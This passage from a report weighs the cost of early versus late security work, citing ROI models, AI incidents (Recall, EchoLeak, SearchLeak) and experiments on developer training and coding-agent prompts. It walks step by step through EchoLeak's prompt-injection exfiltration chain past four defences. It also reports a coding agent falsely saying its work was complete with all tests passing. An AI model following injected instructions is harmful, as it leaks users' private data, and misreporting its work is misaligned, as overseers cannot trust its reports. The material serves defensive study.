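Economists have a different way of asking when security work pays. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, built a mathematical model of a company that can spend money on security both before and after it releases a system. They started from an existing model of what happens after release, which works like this:

1. The company owns an asset worth 1,000 units, and there are 25 ways to attack it, some cheaper for the attacker than others.
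2. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the company has not blocked, provided it is profitable, and takes 2.5% of the asset.
3. The company can block an attack for 1 unit per round, but it is unsure which attacks are cheapest, so it may pay for the wrong defences.

In this model, it can make sense for a company to do little in advance and block each attack after it happens, provided that a successful attack wouldn't be a catastrophe, the company can't tell where attackers will strike, and it can change its defences cheaply. A small company with few users and no sensitive data might be in this position, and many of the independent developers saw themselves roughly this way.

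Heitzenrater and colleagues added two steps the company can take before release: design reviews, which cost 3 units each and are 60% effective, and tests, which cost 1 unit each and are 30% effective. Both make the company less uncertain about where it is weak and make each successive attack more expensive than the last. The size of that increase is √(1 + 0.6 × reviews + 0.3 × tests), which is 1 with no early work, about 1.4 with one review and one test, and about 3.6 with eight reviews and 24 tests. Because of the square root, each extra review adds less than the one before.

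The model then produced these returns on the company's total spending on security:

| Work before release | Return on security investment | Best number of defences at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 0 |
| None, but the company knows exactly which attacks are cheapest | 33.5 | 11 |
| 1 review, 1 test | 34.5 | 5 |
| 1 review, 5 tests | 39.4 | 4 |
| 5 reviews, 1 test | 40.6 | 4 |
| 8 reviews, 24 tests | 44.6 | 3 |
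| 25 reviews, 25 tests | 42.6 | 3 |

The first review and test together produce nearly half of the largest improvement in the table. The gains shrink after that. With 25 of each, the return falls because the company is paying for reviews that find very little. This would favour having an attacker join a few design meetings over keeping a large permanent orange team. It makes little difference whether the company adds four reviews or four tests, although the reviews cost three times as much.

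The model is not evidence that early repairs are cheaper, because Heitzenrater and colleagues assumed it. They based the assumption on Boehm's work and the 2004 NASA report, and made the cost of a repair rise tenfold with each phase. But the assumption has little effect on the results. In the model, a design review costs 3 units and repairing a flaw costs 0.01. If a repair cost 1 unit instead, as much as one round of defence after release, a review with its repairs would cost about 3.6 units rather than 3. The benefit of a review comes mainly from making attacks harder and from learning where to defend.

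The case for early work in this model therefore depends on how much a review hinders attackers, which nobody measured. The researchers chose the square-root formula because its shape was plausible, and took the 60% and 30% figures from studies of ordinary reviews and code-scanning tools. A design review by people who know nothing about attacks might be 60% effective at finding ordinary mistakes and still miss the chatbot's trust in the browser. Orange teams exist to make reviews better at hindering attackers, so this effect would be worth measuring.

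Some of the other assumptions make early work look better than it is: the team fixes every flaw it finds, every fix is correct, and the company loses nothing by launching later. Assuming a single installation of the software makes early work look worse, because a company with many customers pays for a design review once and each customer benefits from it. Heitzenrater and Simpson, in *Software Security Investment*, describe such models as simplifications that help managers compare early and late spending. Their calculations favour early work most when a company is initially very unsure of its weaknesses, its reviews are good at finding them, and it stops reviewing before the reviews cost more than the losses they prevent.

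### Working out whether training pays

A company can do a simpler calculation with its own numbers. Suppose it trains 20 developers for two days at $800 per person per day, a total of $32,000. As a result, they find three flaws a year during design that testers would otherwise have found late. Each takes $1,000 to fix early, a little more than a day of one person's time. The yearly saving is the number of flaws, times the cost of an early repair, times the cost ratio minus one:

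| Cost ratio | Where a ratio of about this size comes from | Saving on three flaws | Flaws a year needed to recover $32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Design defects that reached acceptance testing (Menzies and colleagues) | $900 | 107 |
| 7 | Repairs after deployment compared with testing (Soo Hoo's team) | $18,000 | 6 |
| 100 | Testing compared with design (Wright) | $297,000 | 1 |

The training pays for itself within a year if the cost ratio is above about 11.7. This threshold is far above any ratio in the 171 projects and far below Wright's scale, so whether the training looks worthwhile depends almost entirely on which source the company trusts. The estimated return is ninefold using Wright's numbers, but using the project records, the company would lose nearly all of the money.

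The ratio needed to break even also depends on the other numbers. If the developers caught ten flaws a year instead of three, a ratio of 4.2 would be enough. If an early repair cost only $100, the ratio would have to be about 108. Training may also have benefits beyond the first year. At a ratio of 7, the company would recover its money before the end of the second year if the developers stayed and remembered what they had learned. At 1.3, it would take more than 35 years.

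A design session is easier to justify than a course. The pump company's meeting involved four people, and if it took half a day at the same rate, it cost $1,600. Catching a single flaw that cost $1,000 to fix early would pay for the meeting if fixing it late would have cost more than 2.6 times as much. The company found several flaws. But a design session requires an available red-teamer, and developers without training may get less out of it.

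So far the calculation covers only repairs. The company also gains if training makes a successful attack less likely. That gain is the drop in the yearly probability of a breach multiplied by the cost of a breach. When Wright gave the talk again at DefCamp in 2017, the slides put the cost of a single data breach at over $3.5 million. The figure is old and won't fit every company, but it shows the scale. If training cut the yearly probability of such a breach by one percentage point, say from 5% to 4%, it would be worth $35,000 a year. That alone would cover the training, even if late repairs cost no more than early ones.

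With a loss that large, the cost ratio hardly matters unless it is very high. At a ratio of 1.3, avoided breaches would be worth nearly 40 times as much as cheaper repairs. For a company that would lose only $100,000 in a breach, the same one-point reduction would be worth $1,000 a year, and training would have to cut the probability by about 31 percentage points to pay for itself.

Some of these benefits are easy to count twice. If testers would have found all three flaws before release anyway, finding them sooner makes repairs cheaper but prevents no breaches. Training prevents a breach only when it removes a flaw that would otherwise have reached customers. To include breaches in its calculation, a company therefore has to estimate how many flaws its testers miss, which it cannot learn from the flaws they find.

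The reduction in probability matters most and is also the hardest number to obtain. To detect a fall from 5% to 4% in the annual chance of a breach by the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to follow about 6,700 companies with training and as many without it for a year. No company can learn this from its own history, because at those rates it would expect one breach every 20 or 25 years. Managers who justify an orange team by the breaches it will prevent may well be right, but they are guessing how much it reduces the risk.

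## Deployed AI systems: what late fixes have cost

The repair costs in the project records come from software that people wrote line by line. When a tester finds a fault in such a program, a programmer can usually find and change the code responsible. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training, and no single line produces it, so late repairs could cost more in AI than in ordinary software. That depends on where the flaw is, though, and the best-documented cases mostly involve the ordinary software around a model.

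### Why a repair might cost more

Publicly known software flaws usually receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which security staff use to track what they have to repair. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers too. They distinguished a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which limits the harm but leaves the flaw in place. They concluded that nobody knew how to fix a vulnerable learning algorithm or defend a trained model, so the new entries would stay open indefinitely.

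One of their examples was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors. A company that uses such a detector in its security cameras can't fix this by correcting a line of code. It could make everyone on the site wear a uniform, or it could switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images, because a pattern that fools an infrared detector is harder to make. If the company had considered this attack before installing its cameras, it would have needed to buy only one set.

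A supplier can sometimes repair a model directly. Spring and colleagues mention a 2019 flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition lock, which Apple fixed by improving the models. But retraining can be expensive, and Musser and colleagues warned that it may also make a model worse at its normal tasks, so developers have to repeat their ordinary tests as well as check that the attack no longer works. This adds little work for the payment company in the design session, which already trains and tests a new classifier every month. The pump company rents its language model and cannot retrain it.

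Poisoned data is hard to remove once a model has learned from it. Every training example adjusts the same weights, so a company can't delete a bad example from a model the way it could delete a record from a database. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data, which the company can do only if it knows which data was bad. It also has to deal with any models it built from the first one. Musser and colleagues noted that when many devices run their own adapted versions of a central model, a repair to one version may not work on the others.

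Developers may also have to fix the same weakness repeatedly, because attackers can reword a blocked attack. Spring and colleagues observed that guidance on defending models was changing quickly because researchers soon showed most of it to be inadequate.

Late fixes to agents also disrupt their users' work. Suppose the pump company had launched its first design, and the sales staff had spent a year letting the assistant answer customers overnight. A developer would need only a few minutes to withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail, but someone would then have to answer those customers. Ordinary software has this problem too, but it is likely to be worse with agents, because people give them broad permissions so that they can take over work.

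Some AI repairs take unusually little work, however. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the code around it once for every customer, whereas conventional software may need a patch on thousands of machines. Some flaws also could not have been fixed early. According to Musser and colleagues, some weaknesses arise from a complex interaction between the data and the training algorithm and are hard to predict until training has finished. Developers in a design session cannot find out which T-shirt will mislead a detector, but they can limit what the detector can do when it is misled.

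### Microsoft Recall, 2024 to 2026

Recall captures a Windows user's screen every few seconds and uses AI to make the images searchable. Microsoft planned to release a preview to buyers of its new Copilot+ computers in June 2024. According to Voss, who writes a technology blog, the first version was on by default and kept most of its data as readable text. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, released a tool that could extract the data.

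| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Microsoft announces Recall |
| Early June 2024 | Microsoft makes Recall opt-in, requires a Windows Hello sign-in and encrypts the search index |
| 13 June 2024 | Microsoft withdraws the general preview, five days before it was due |
| 27 September 2024 | Microsoft publishes a new architecture |
| November 2024 | Volunteer testers receive the redesigned preview |
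| 25 April 2025 | Microsoft releases Recall to the public |
| 6 March 2026 | Hagenah reports a way around the new protections |
| 3 April 2026 | Microsoft closes the report, saying that Recall is working as designed |

The original problems were design flaws, since Recall was doing what its designers had planned. Someone thinking like an attacker during the design stage would very likely have asked what else on the computer could open the database. Directions on Microsoft (2024), from an analyst firm that follows the company, explains that Recall had little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted a surprise on launch day. That left outsiders to find the flaws in public, though it doesn't show what Microsoft's own security staff knew.

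The June changes in Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) look fairly modest. The redesign in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) goes much further. It encrypts each picture with its own key and moves the search into an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. Microsoft's offensive security team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside company did its own design review and penetration test. Having attackers review a design is orange-team work, but Microsoft reported this review four months after announcing the product.

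Volunteer testers got their preview of Recall about five months after the date planned for the general preview. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*, reported that the public release came nearly a year after the announcement. Late discovery accounts for only part of that delay, because Microsoft would have needed some of those months to build the safer version anyway. The published changes were to storage, permissions and sign-in and did not involve retraining a model, so Recall is better evidence about redesigning ordinary software than about anything specific to AI.

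The 2026 dispute was about a program that runs outside the enclave and displays Recall's timeline. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Hagenah's second tool inserts code into this program and, once the user has signed in, copies whatever the enclave has decrypted. Hagenah praised the enclave but compared the overall setup to a titanium vault door in a drywall wall.

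Microsoft had already drawn this boundary in the 2024 architecture and labelled the display program untrusted, so a design session would not have needed to discover it. Microsoft had also said that time limits on each sign-in would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with the user, which is roughly what Hagenah's tool does. According to PC Gamer, a full fix would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. That would have been a huge job in May 2024 too, so finding the weakness earlier might have saved little work. The only easy way for Microsoft to avoid the weakness would have been not to collect the pictures.

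### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed an attack on it that needed one email and no click from the victim. The email contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could retrieve the email along with company documents and follow those instructions. Microsoft had four defences, and the attack got past each of them:

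1. A classifier looked for prompt injections. The attackers worded the email as a request to its human reader.
2. A filter removed web links from Copilot's answers. It missed links written in a less common format, in which the address appears separately at the end.
3. A link normally needs a click. The attackers made Copilot insert an image instead, because the employee's software fetches images automatically, and they put the stolen text in the image's address.
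4. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw after about three months of studying how Copilot worked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim builds a working attack and reports it to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first repair |
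| May 2025 | Microsoft finds related problems and completes the repair on its own servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim make the flaw public |

Microsoft said no customer had to install anything, and there was no evidence that criminals had used the attack. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the repair took five months, which was on the "(very) high side". He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and educating them about the vulnerability. If so, some of the repair time went to teaching developers about an attack, and an orange team could have taught them in advance. However, Gruss was describing another company's work, and Aim, which found the flaw, benefits if customers think such flaws are hard to fix.

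EchoLeak combined an implementation bug with a design flaw. The link filter was supposed to remove links, but its code missed some. The deeper problem was that one model read strangers' emails together with private files, and its answers could cause data to leave the company. Gruss called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw". On the day of the announcement, Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that variants of the attack had already appeared in a dozen products.

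A design session could have found that path on a diagram without predicting the four steps. Microsoft had built a classifier to detect prompt injection, so it must have known about the danger. Its designers had chosen to filter what passed through the model rather than separate the emails from the files. An orange team would therefore have had to persuade them that separation was worth any loss of usefulness, as well as point out the danger.

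The repair left most of that choice in place. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the missed type of link from incoming mail. It also gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which makes the assistant less helpful. These are mitigations, in Spring and colleagues' terms. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside the tags, but that also relies on a model that can be misled. The pump company's design, in which the component that searches files never receives the email, would have provided stronger separation.

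### SearchLeak, 2026

A year later, researchers found another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time through its search function. The Next Web reported that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Varonis, the security company that found it, published the details eleven days later in *SearchLeak* (2026). If an employee clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, an attacker could have stolen their emails, meeting details, private files and sign-in codes for other accounts. Software that blocks suspicious links was unlikely to stop the attack because the address was genuine. The dates of the CVE listing and the publication don't show how long the repair took.

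The attack began with text in the link, which Copilot treated as a request from the employee. This appears to be a design flaw much like the chatbot's trust in the browser, and asking who wrote the text would probably expose it. The other two parts were familiar web bugs. One was a timing error that let an attacker insert code into a page, and the other was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server fetch an address the attacker chooses.

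EchoLeak's last step had also relied on a Microsoft server that fetched an attacker's address. Wright hoped orange teams would reduce this sort of recurrence, although two incidents in one product are too few to calculate a repeat-finding rate. Outsiders also can't tell whether the same developers worked on both parts of Copilot, or whether anyone had taught the second group about the first attack.

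### Costs that cases cannot supply

All three cases come from Microsoft, a very large company, and became public because the flaws were dramatic, so they cannot show how much work or money a late repair typically takes. None of the accounts gives the engineers' hours or the money spent, and elapsed time is a poor substitute. A five-month repair might occupy a large team for the whole period, or a small team for two weeks after a long wait for the right people. The cases also leave out flaws that companies prevented, because these produce no incident to report. For example, a red-teamer might persuade the designers of an email assistant to keep strangers' messages away from private files.

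A remediation rate, the share of reported flaws that a company fixes, would be more informative, ideally together with the time fixes take. To compare AI with other software, researchers would need to count flaws the same way for both, and it is hard to decide what counts as a flaw in a model. Musser and colleagues gave the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system. The person could be attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. AI's remediation rate would be close to zero if a survey counted each of these vulnerabilities as an open flaw, but it might look normal if the survey left them out.

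Counting only serious flaws does not solve the problem. When Spring and colleagues applied the standard severity scale to a general weakness in image classifiers, it scored the maximum of 10, even assuming that no secrets would leak. They suspected that the scale was unsuitable. People may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Hagenah would count the 2026 report on Recall as an unfixed flaw, but Microsoft would not count it at all.

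Companies that sell penetration tests have the best records for such a comparison, since they often retest a system after it is repaired. But they also sell more tests if customers believe AI is insecure and developers are slow to fix it. A low remediation rate from one of these companies would be credible only if the company published how it defines a serious flaw and how many systems it tested.

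### Cheaper bugs and riskier patches

Fixing ordinary code late may be getting easier in 2026, because AI has become good at finding bugs and can help fix them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The browser maker Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. If a company can search its whole program for a type of mistake overnight, preventing each instance matters less than it used to.

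Finding bugs has outpaced fixing them, though. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns that AI produces bug reports faster than many projects can handle. It advises developers never to trust an AI patch blindly, because AI often treats a symptom and leaves the cause, breaks a neighbouring feature or introduces a new weakness. Every patch should go through automated tests and human review, which take time even when AI writes the patch.

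Attackers also use AI, which gives defenders less time for checks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Google's warning that criminals now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Any customer that waits to test a patch before installing it is therefore in more danger than before.

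Rushed patches can cause failures of their own. In October 2026 researchers announced serious flaws, found with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Companies and governments hurried to update their systems, and there were some limited outages. On 17 November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the agency.

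The other outages that month are weaker evidence. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, but said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its payment delays on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for problems the next day. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Experts who spoke to The Straits Times thought hurried patching was probably a major factor overall. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov, said emergency patches often go into essential systems within hours and without full testing. His company sells automated attack testing, so it has an interest in companies finding flaws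 sooner.

Not every vulnerability needs an emergency patch. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and prompt patches may have prevented others. Still, a company that installs every patch immediately risks an outage each time, often to fix a flaw that no one was going to use.

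These figures and outages come from conventional software, and this report has no comparable count of flaws in AI products. They are still relevant because AI products contain a lot of conventional code, including the filters and web pages that failed in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

### Why design flaws gain less

AI is well suited to finding code bugs because it can often test its own guesses. If it predicts that an input will crash a program, it can run the program with that input. Developers can then keep the input as a permanent test to catch the bug if it returns. A design flaw may offer no such check, because the program does what its designers intended and the dispute is over whether they should have intended it. For example, Hagenah and Microsoft seem to agree on how Recall's display program works, so a better bug-finder would not settle whether that design is acceptable.

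Repairing a design also takes work that AI cannot do by writing code. AI might write the divided version of the pump company's assistant in an afternoon, but the company would still have to decide which features to give up, test the new version on its own mail, and persuade the sales staff to approve messages that the assistant used to send by itself. As programming gets cheaper, these tasks will make up a larger share of the total cost.

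Cheaper repairs weaken one argument for training. In the earlier calculation, catching three flaws early saved $18,000 a year at a cost ratio of 7. If AI cut the cost of both early and late repairs to a tenth, the ratio would still be 7, but the saving would be only $1,800. A company that trains developers mainly to prevent coding mistakes should therefore expect smaller savings than it would have a few years ago. The saving from catching a design flaw early should shrink less, because much of the cost of fixing one late comes from decisions, testing and changes to people's work.

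AI bug-finding can still make a design flaw harder to exploit. EchoLeak needed a gap in the link filter and a Teams service that would fetch any address, and a tool that found either one first would have broken that attack. But attackers can use similar tools to look for another gap, and each new gap may expose the same private files until the design changes. If Copilot had kept those files away from any model that was reading a stranger's email, the email could not have made the model leak them, whatever the filter missed.

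## Controlled experiments on security training and prompting

Researchers could test whether security training changes what developers design by training some developers, leaving similar ones untrained, and comparing their later designs. Case histories like EchoLeak cannot show what the same builders would have designed with better training. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with people who build AI systems, but researchers have tested parts of the idea by giving courses to people and security instructions to the coding agents that now write much of the code.

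### Courses and contests about attacks on AI

A programme at Loyola University Chicago comes closest to orange-team teaching. *Toward Experiential Security and Privacy Training for AI Practitioners*, by Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, describes two versions of it. The first had 12 fortnightly workshops from May to October 2024. The second covered the same core content in six weekly workshops in January and February 2025. Each evening session combined a lecture or panel with an hour in the lab, where participants attacked models, tried out defences and assessed risks.

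The researchers concluded that the shorter programme gave comparable learning and better completion. Eleven of 30 people finished it, compared with five of 26 for the longer programme, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on learning is much weaker. Only two people from the longer programme answered the final survey, and each got 24 of its 30 knowledge questions right. In the shorter programme, 19 people took a test at the start and five took one at the end, and the average score on AI security questions rose from 20% to 56%.

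That is a large rise, but the five who stayed may have known more than the others to begin with. Their scores also varied widely, with two answering 12 or more of the 15 questions correctly and the other three answering three, six and seven. The study had no untrained comparison group and did not assign people to the two formats at random. The tests measured what participants knew, not whether they went on to design safer systems. An independent evaluator noticed that some participants could not unzip a file, which suggests that a course open to everyone may lose lab time to basic computing.

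Kakkad and colleagues tested their poisoning contest on 15 students, who answered questions about their attitudes before and after two 15-minute challenges. In the easier challenge, students only had to feed a model suitable sentences until it classified products confidently, and 12 succeeded. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie. Nobody succeeded, but more students saw a connection between machine learning and security after the contest than before it. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had advertised for security or contest enthusiasts.

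Such limited evaluation is common in security teaching. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (2024) reviews courses in a related field and finds no agreement on how rigorously to evaluate them. Teachers relied mostly on students' own reports, grades or anecdotes, and the most thorough evaluation added a quiz to each survey.

### Experiments with ordinary developers

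Some experiments on ordinary software are better controlled. One tested an idea behind the orange team, that people learn more from flaws in their own work than from general examples. Frazier and Damevski (2026), in *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, randomly divided 71 students into two groups after the students had handed in their final projects. One group saw their own code with a security flaw that a language model had inserted, and the other saw a textbook example of the same flaw.

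In written comments, students found the flaws in their own code clearer and more relevant, but their ratings did not show that they had learned more. On a scale of one to five, understanding averaged 4.27 with their own code and 4.40 with the textbook example, and ratings did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about learning. Ratings in both groups were so high that there was little room for improvement. Students were also judging their own understanding, which may be a poor guide to whether they could find the next flaw.

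Even developers who understand security may not apply it when nobody asks them to. Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to write code for storing users' passwords. They told half to store the passwords securely and the others that the study was about how easy a programming interface was to use. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), which Naiakshina co-wrote, recounts that students who understood the security concepts did not always produce a secure solution.

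In a follow-up, copying and pasting code improved security. This lends some support to Kalin and colleagues' proposal that orange teams supply ready-made design patterns, because a developer can copy a good example without fully understanding it. But the source of the example matters. Jost and colleagues also describe a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, in which those who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

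Jost and colleagues' own experiment tested AI tools rather than training. They hired 159 developers through Upwork to build part of a web application using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version, and asked all of them to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked each program for five types of vulnerability. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the more experienced developers may have differed in other ways too. The study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one. Today's coding agents are also far more capable than the assistants it tested.

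Rewards can change what developers do without any extra teaching. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 teams (84 students in total) in a software engineering course. Some teams could earn bonus points by reducing the number of security issues per line of code, as counted by automatic scanners. The others were graded the same way, but without the bonus. The rewarded teams had significantly fewer issues per line (p = 0.034), so a lack of incentive was probably part of the problem, as it was for some of the developers in the interviews. But the researchers measured success with the same scanners that decided the rewards, and a scanner would be unlikely to flag the chatbot's trust in the browser.

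The same paper mentions a coding contest in which most teams failed to implement security correctly, mainly because they misunderstood security concepts. This is a good reason to try teaching, but the contest did not compare trained and untrained groups, so it cannot show that teaching works.

Phishing research gives reason for caution about general awareness courses. Nazari and colleagues cite an eight-month study by Ho and colleagues (2025), which found no correlation between how recently employees had completed training and how well they avoided phishing emails. They also cite a meta-analysis that found positive effects from cybersecurity training, but they consider those effects insufficient.

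Avoiding phishing is a different skill from designing a secure system. An employee has to notice one deceptive message among many, probably while distracted, day after day. Developers in a design session have set aside time to look for attacks, with a diagram in front of them. If they find a flaw, they can fix it once for every user. The phishing result is therefore weak evidence about whether developers can learn to recognise a trust boundary, but it is a good reason not to treat course attendance as evidence of safer behaviour.

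### Security reminders for coding agents

A coding agent reads a project's files, writes code and runs tests. It is much easier to experiment on than a person, because researchers can give it the same task with and without an instruction, and the first attempt won't affect the second. As with the pump company's tests, they have to measure both whether the code works and whether it is secure.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The written task said what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked its functions and attacked it. Six agents produced working code for between 74% and 91% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25%. The researchers then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked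 for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working code, no reminder | Working code, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

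A one-sentence reminder made the code from three of the models much more secure, with almost no loss of function. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but had not done so unasked, rather like some of the students who stored passwords. Even with the reminder, most of their solutions were still insecure, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved.

The reminder helped most with weaknesses a programmer can fix close to where they occur. With it, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory errors, unsafe file paths and unsafe loading of data. They stayed near the bottom on two other weaknesses: revealing information the program should withhold and letting an attacker choose which addresses a server contacts, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Avoiding these requires knowing who should see which information and which addresses are acceptable, and the task descriptions did not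 include those details.

Insecure existing code can also limit the effect of a security reminder. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on filling in missing functions in real C and C++ projects. Each project had two copies that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Without a reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the secure copies and 42% in the insecure ones, and the average gap across the five agents was 35 percentage points. A general security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figures to 100% and 68%. Code counted as successful if it compiled and resisted a known attack, so these figures are weak evidence of whether it worked well.

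When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. They had rarely warned the user about it when they finished the task. Three of the five agents tested never did, and the best did so 12% of the time. Asking for a separate review therefore seems worthwhile, although the researchers did not test whether the agents would then fix the flaw correctly. Companies also have another reason to get the first version of a system right, since agents may copy its weaknesses into code they add later.

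### Longer rules and security tests

The evidence is mixed on whether a page of rules helps more than a single sentence does. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that four open-weight models wrote more secure code when given descriptions of the relevant weaknesses, but fewer of their programs worked, which largely cancelled the gain. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), extra security guidance slightly increased the number of solutions that were both correct and secure, but again fewer solutions worked.

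Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents after publishing the hypotheses and analysis code. The agents worked on small applications for tasks such as payments and scheduling. None of them wrote any real bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for, with or without the file, so the experiment could not show a security benefit. Three agents passed about as many hidden tests with the file as without it. The pass rate of the fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the file.

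Two of the rules conflicted. One told agents to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request from, say, charging a customer twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for these keys. Codex CLI added the requirement anyway. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. It had passed the tests it wrote itself but failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. With a neutral file of the same length, it passed every hidden test, so the content of the rules probably caused the drop. All 11 steps came from only four applications, and Dhuri ran each condition once, so another run might produce a smaller drop. A company should still test its rules file on ordinary tasks before giving it to every agent.

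Security tests are a more precise form of instruction. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) showed models a set of tests before the models wrote any code, then judged the code with hidden tests that used different inputs and forms of attack. Showing the tests raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by an average of 19.3 percentage points compared with a written requirement alone. The share rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and fell in two.

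This supports Cremen's and Wright's advice to write misuse cases at the start, but the models saw ordinary functional tests as well as security tests, so the security tests may account for only part of the gain. Most of the models were also much smaller than those in today's leading agents. Some programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, so a team that gives its misuse cases to an agent should hold back a few attacks for the final check.

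### Can instructing the agent replace training the person?

For ordinary coding mistakes, it probably can to a considerable extent. A reminder takes one sentence to write, and the evidence that it works is stronger than the evidence for any of the courses above. A company should try it before paying for a course that mainly teaches people to avoid such mistakes. Many developers may not have tried it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, only 14.8% of which contained anything about security. Some developers may put their reminders in individual requests instead.

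*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) concludes that developers must thoroughly verify the code they get from a model, which it calls a paradox because they use the model to save time and generally have trouble spotting security problems. Teaching developers to review an agent's code might therefore do more good than teaching them to write the same code by hand.

An instruction to build securely cannot replace decisions that nobody has made. If the pump company had asked an agent to build its first design "securely", the agent might have validated every address and handled every file safely. But it would not have known from the request that staff save customers' attachments in the shared sales folder. Agents newer than those Wu and colleagues tested may be better at asking about such things, but the company would still have to decide which data the assistant may combine, whom it may write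 to, how much usefulness to give up and who accepts the remaining risk.

Planning also seems to go with better results for agents. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares coding agents' secure and insecure solutions and finds that the secure ones more often included explicit planning for the relevant security problem. This is a correlation, so the planning may partly reflect easier tasks. But it fits the idea that a human or an AI should think about attacks before the code exists.

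Training developers could also improve the instructions they give agents. A developer who has seen a prompt injection can tell an agent that text from an email must never determine who receives a message, and can write a test for it. Without that experience, the developer might only ask for "secure code". We expect the specific instruction to work better, but researchers do not seem to have compared instructions written by trained and untrained people.

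### A trial that would test an orange team

The experiments on people share several weaknesses. Many used students, who are easier to recruit than working developers but rarely face pressure from customers or managers to release a product. Some who remember what prompt injection is on a quiz might still miss it in a design on a whiteboard. Researchers also tended to stop measuring when the course or task ended. None looked at the next system participants designed, which is where an orange team is supposed to make a difference.

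A proper trial would recruit teams that are about to design an AI product and assign them at random to three groups:

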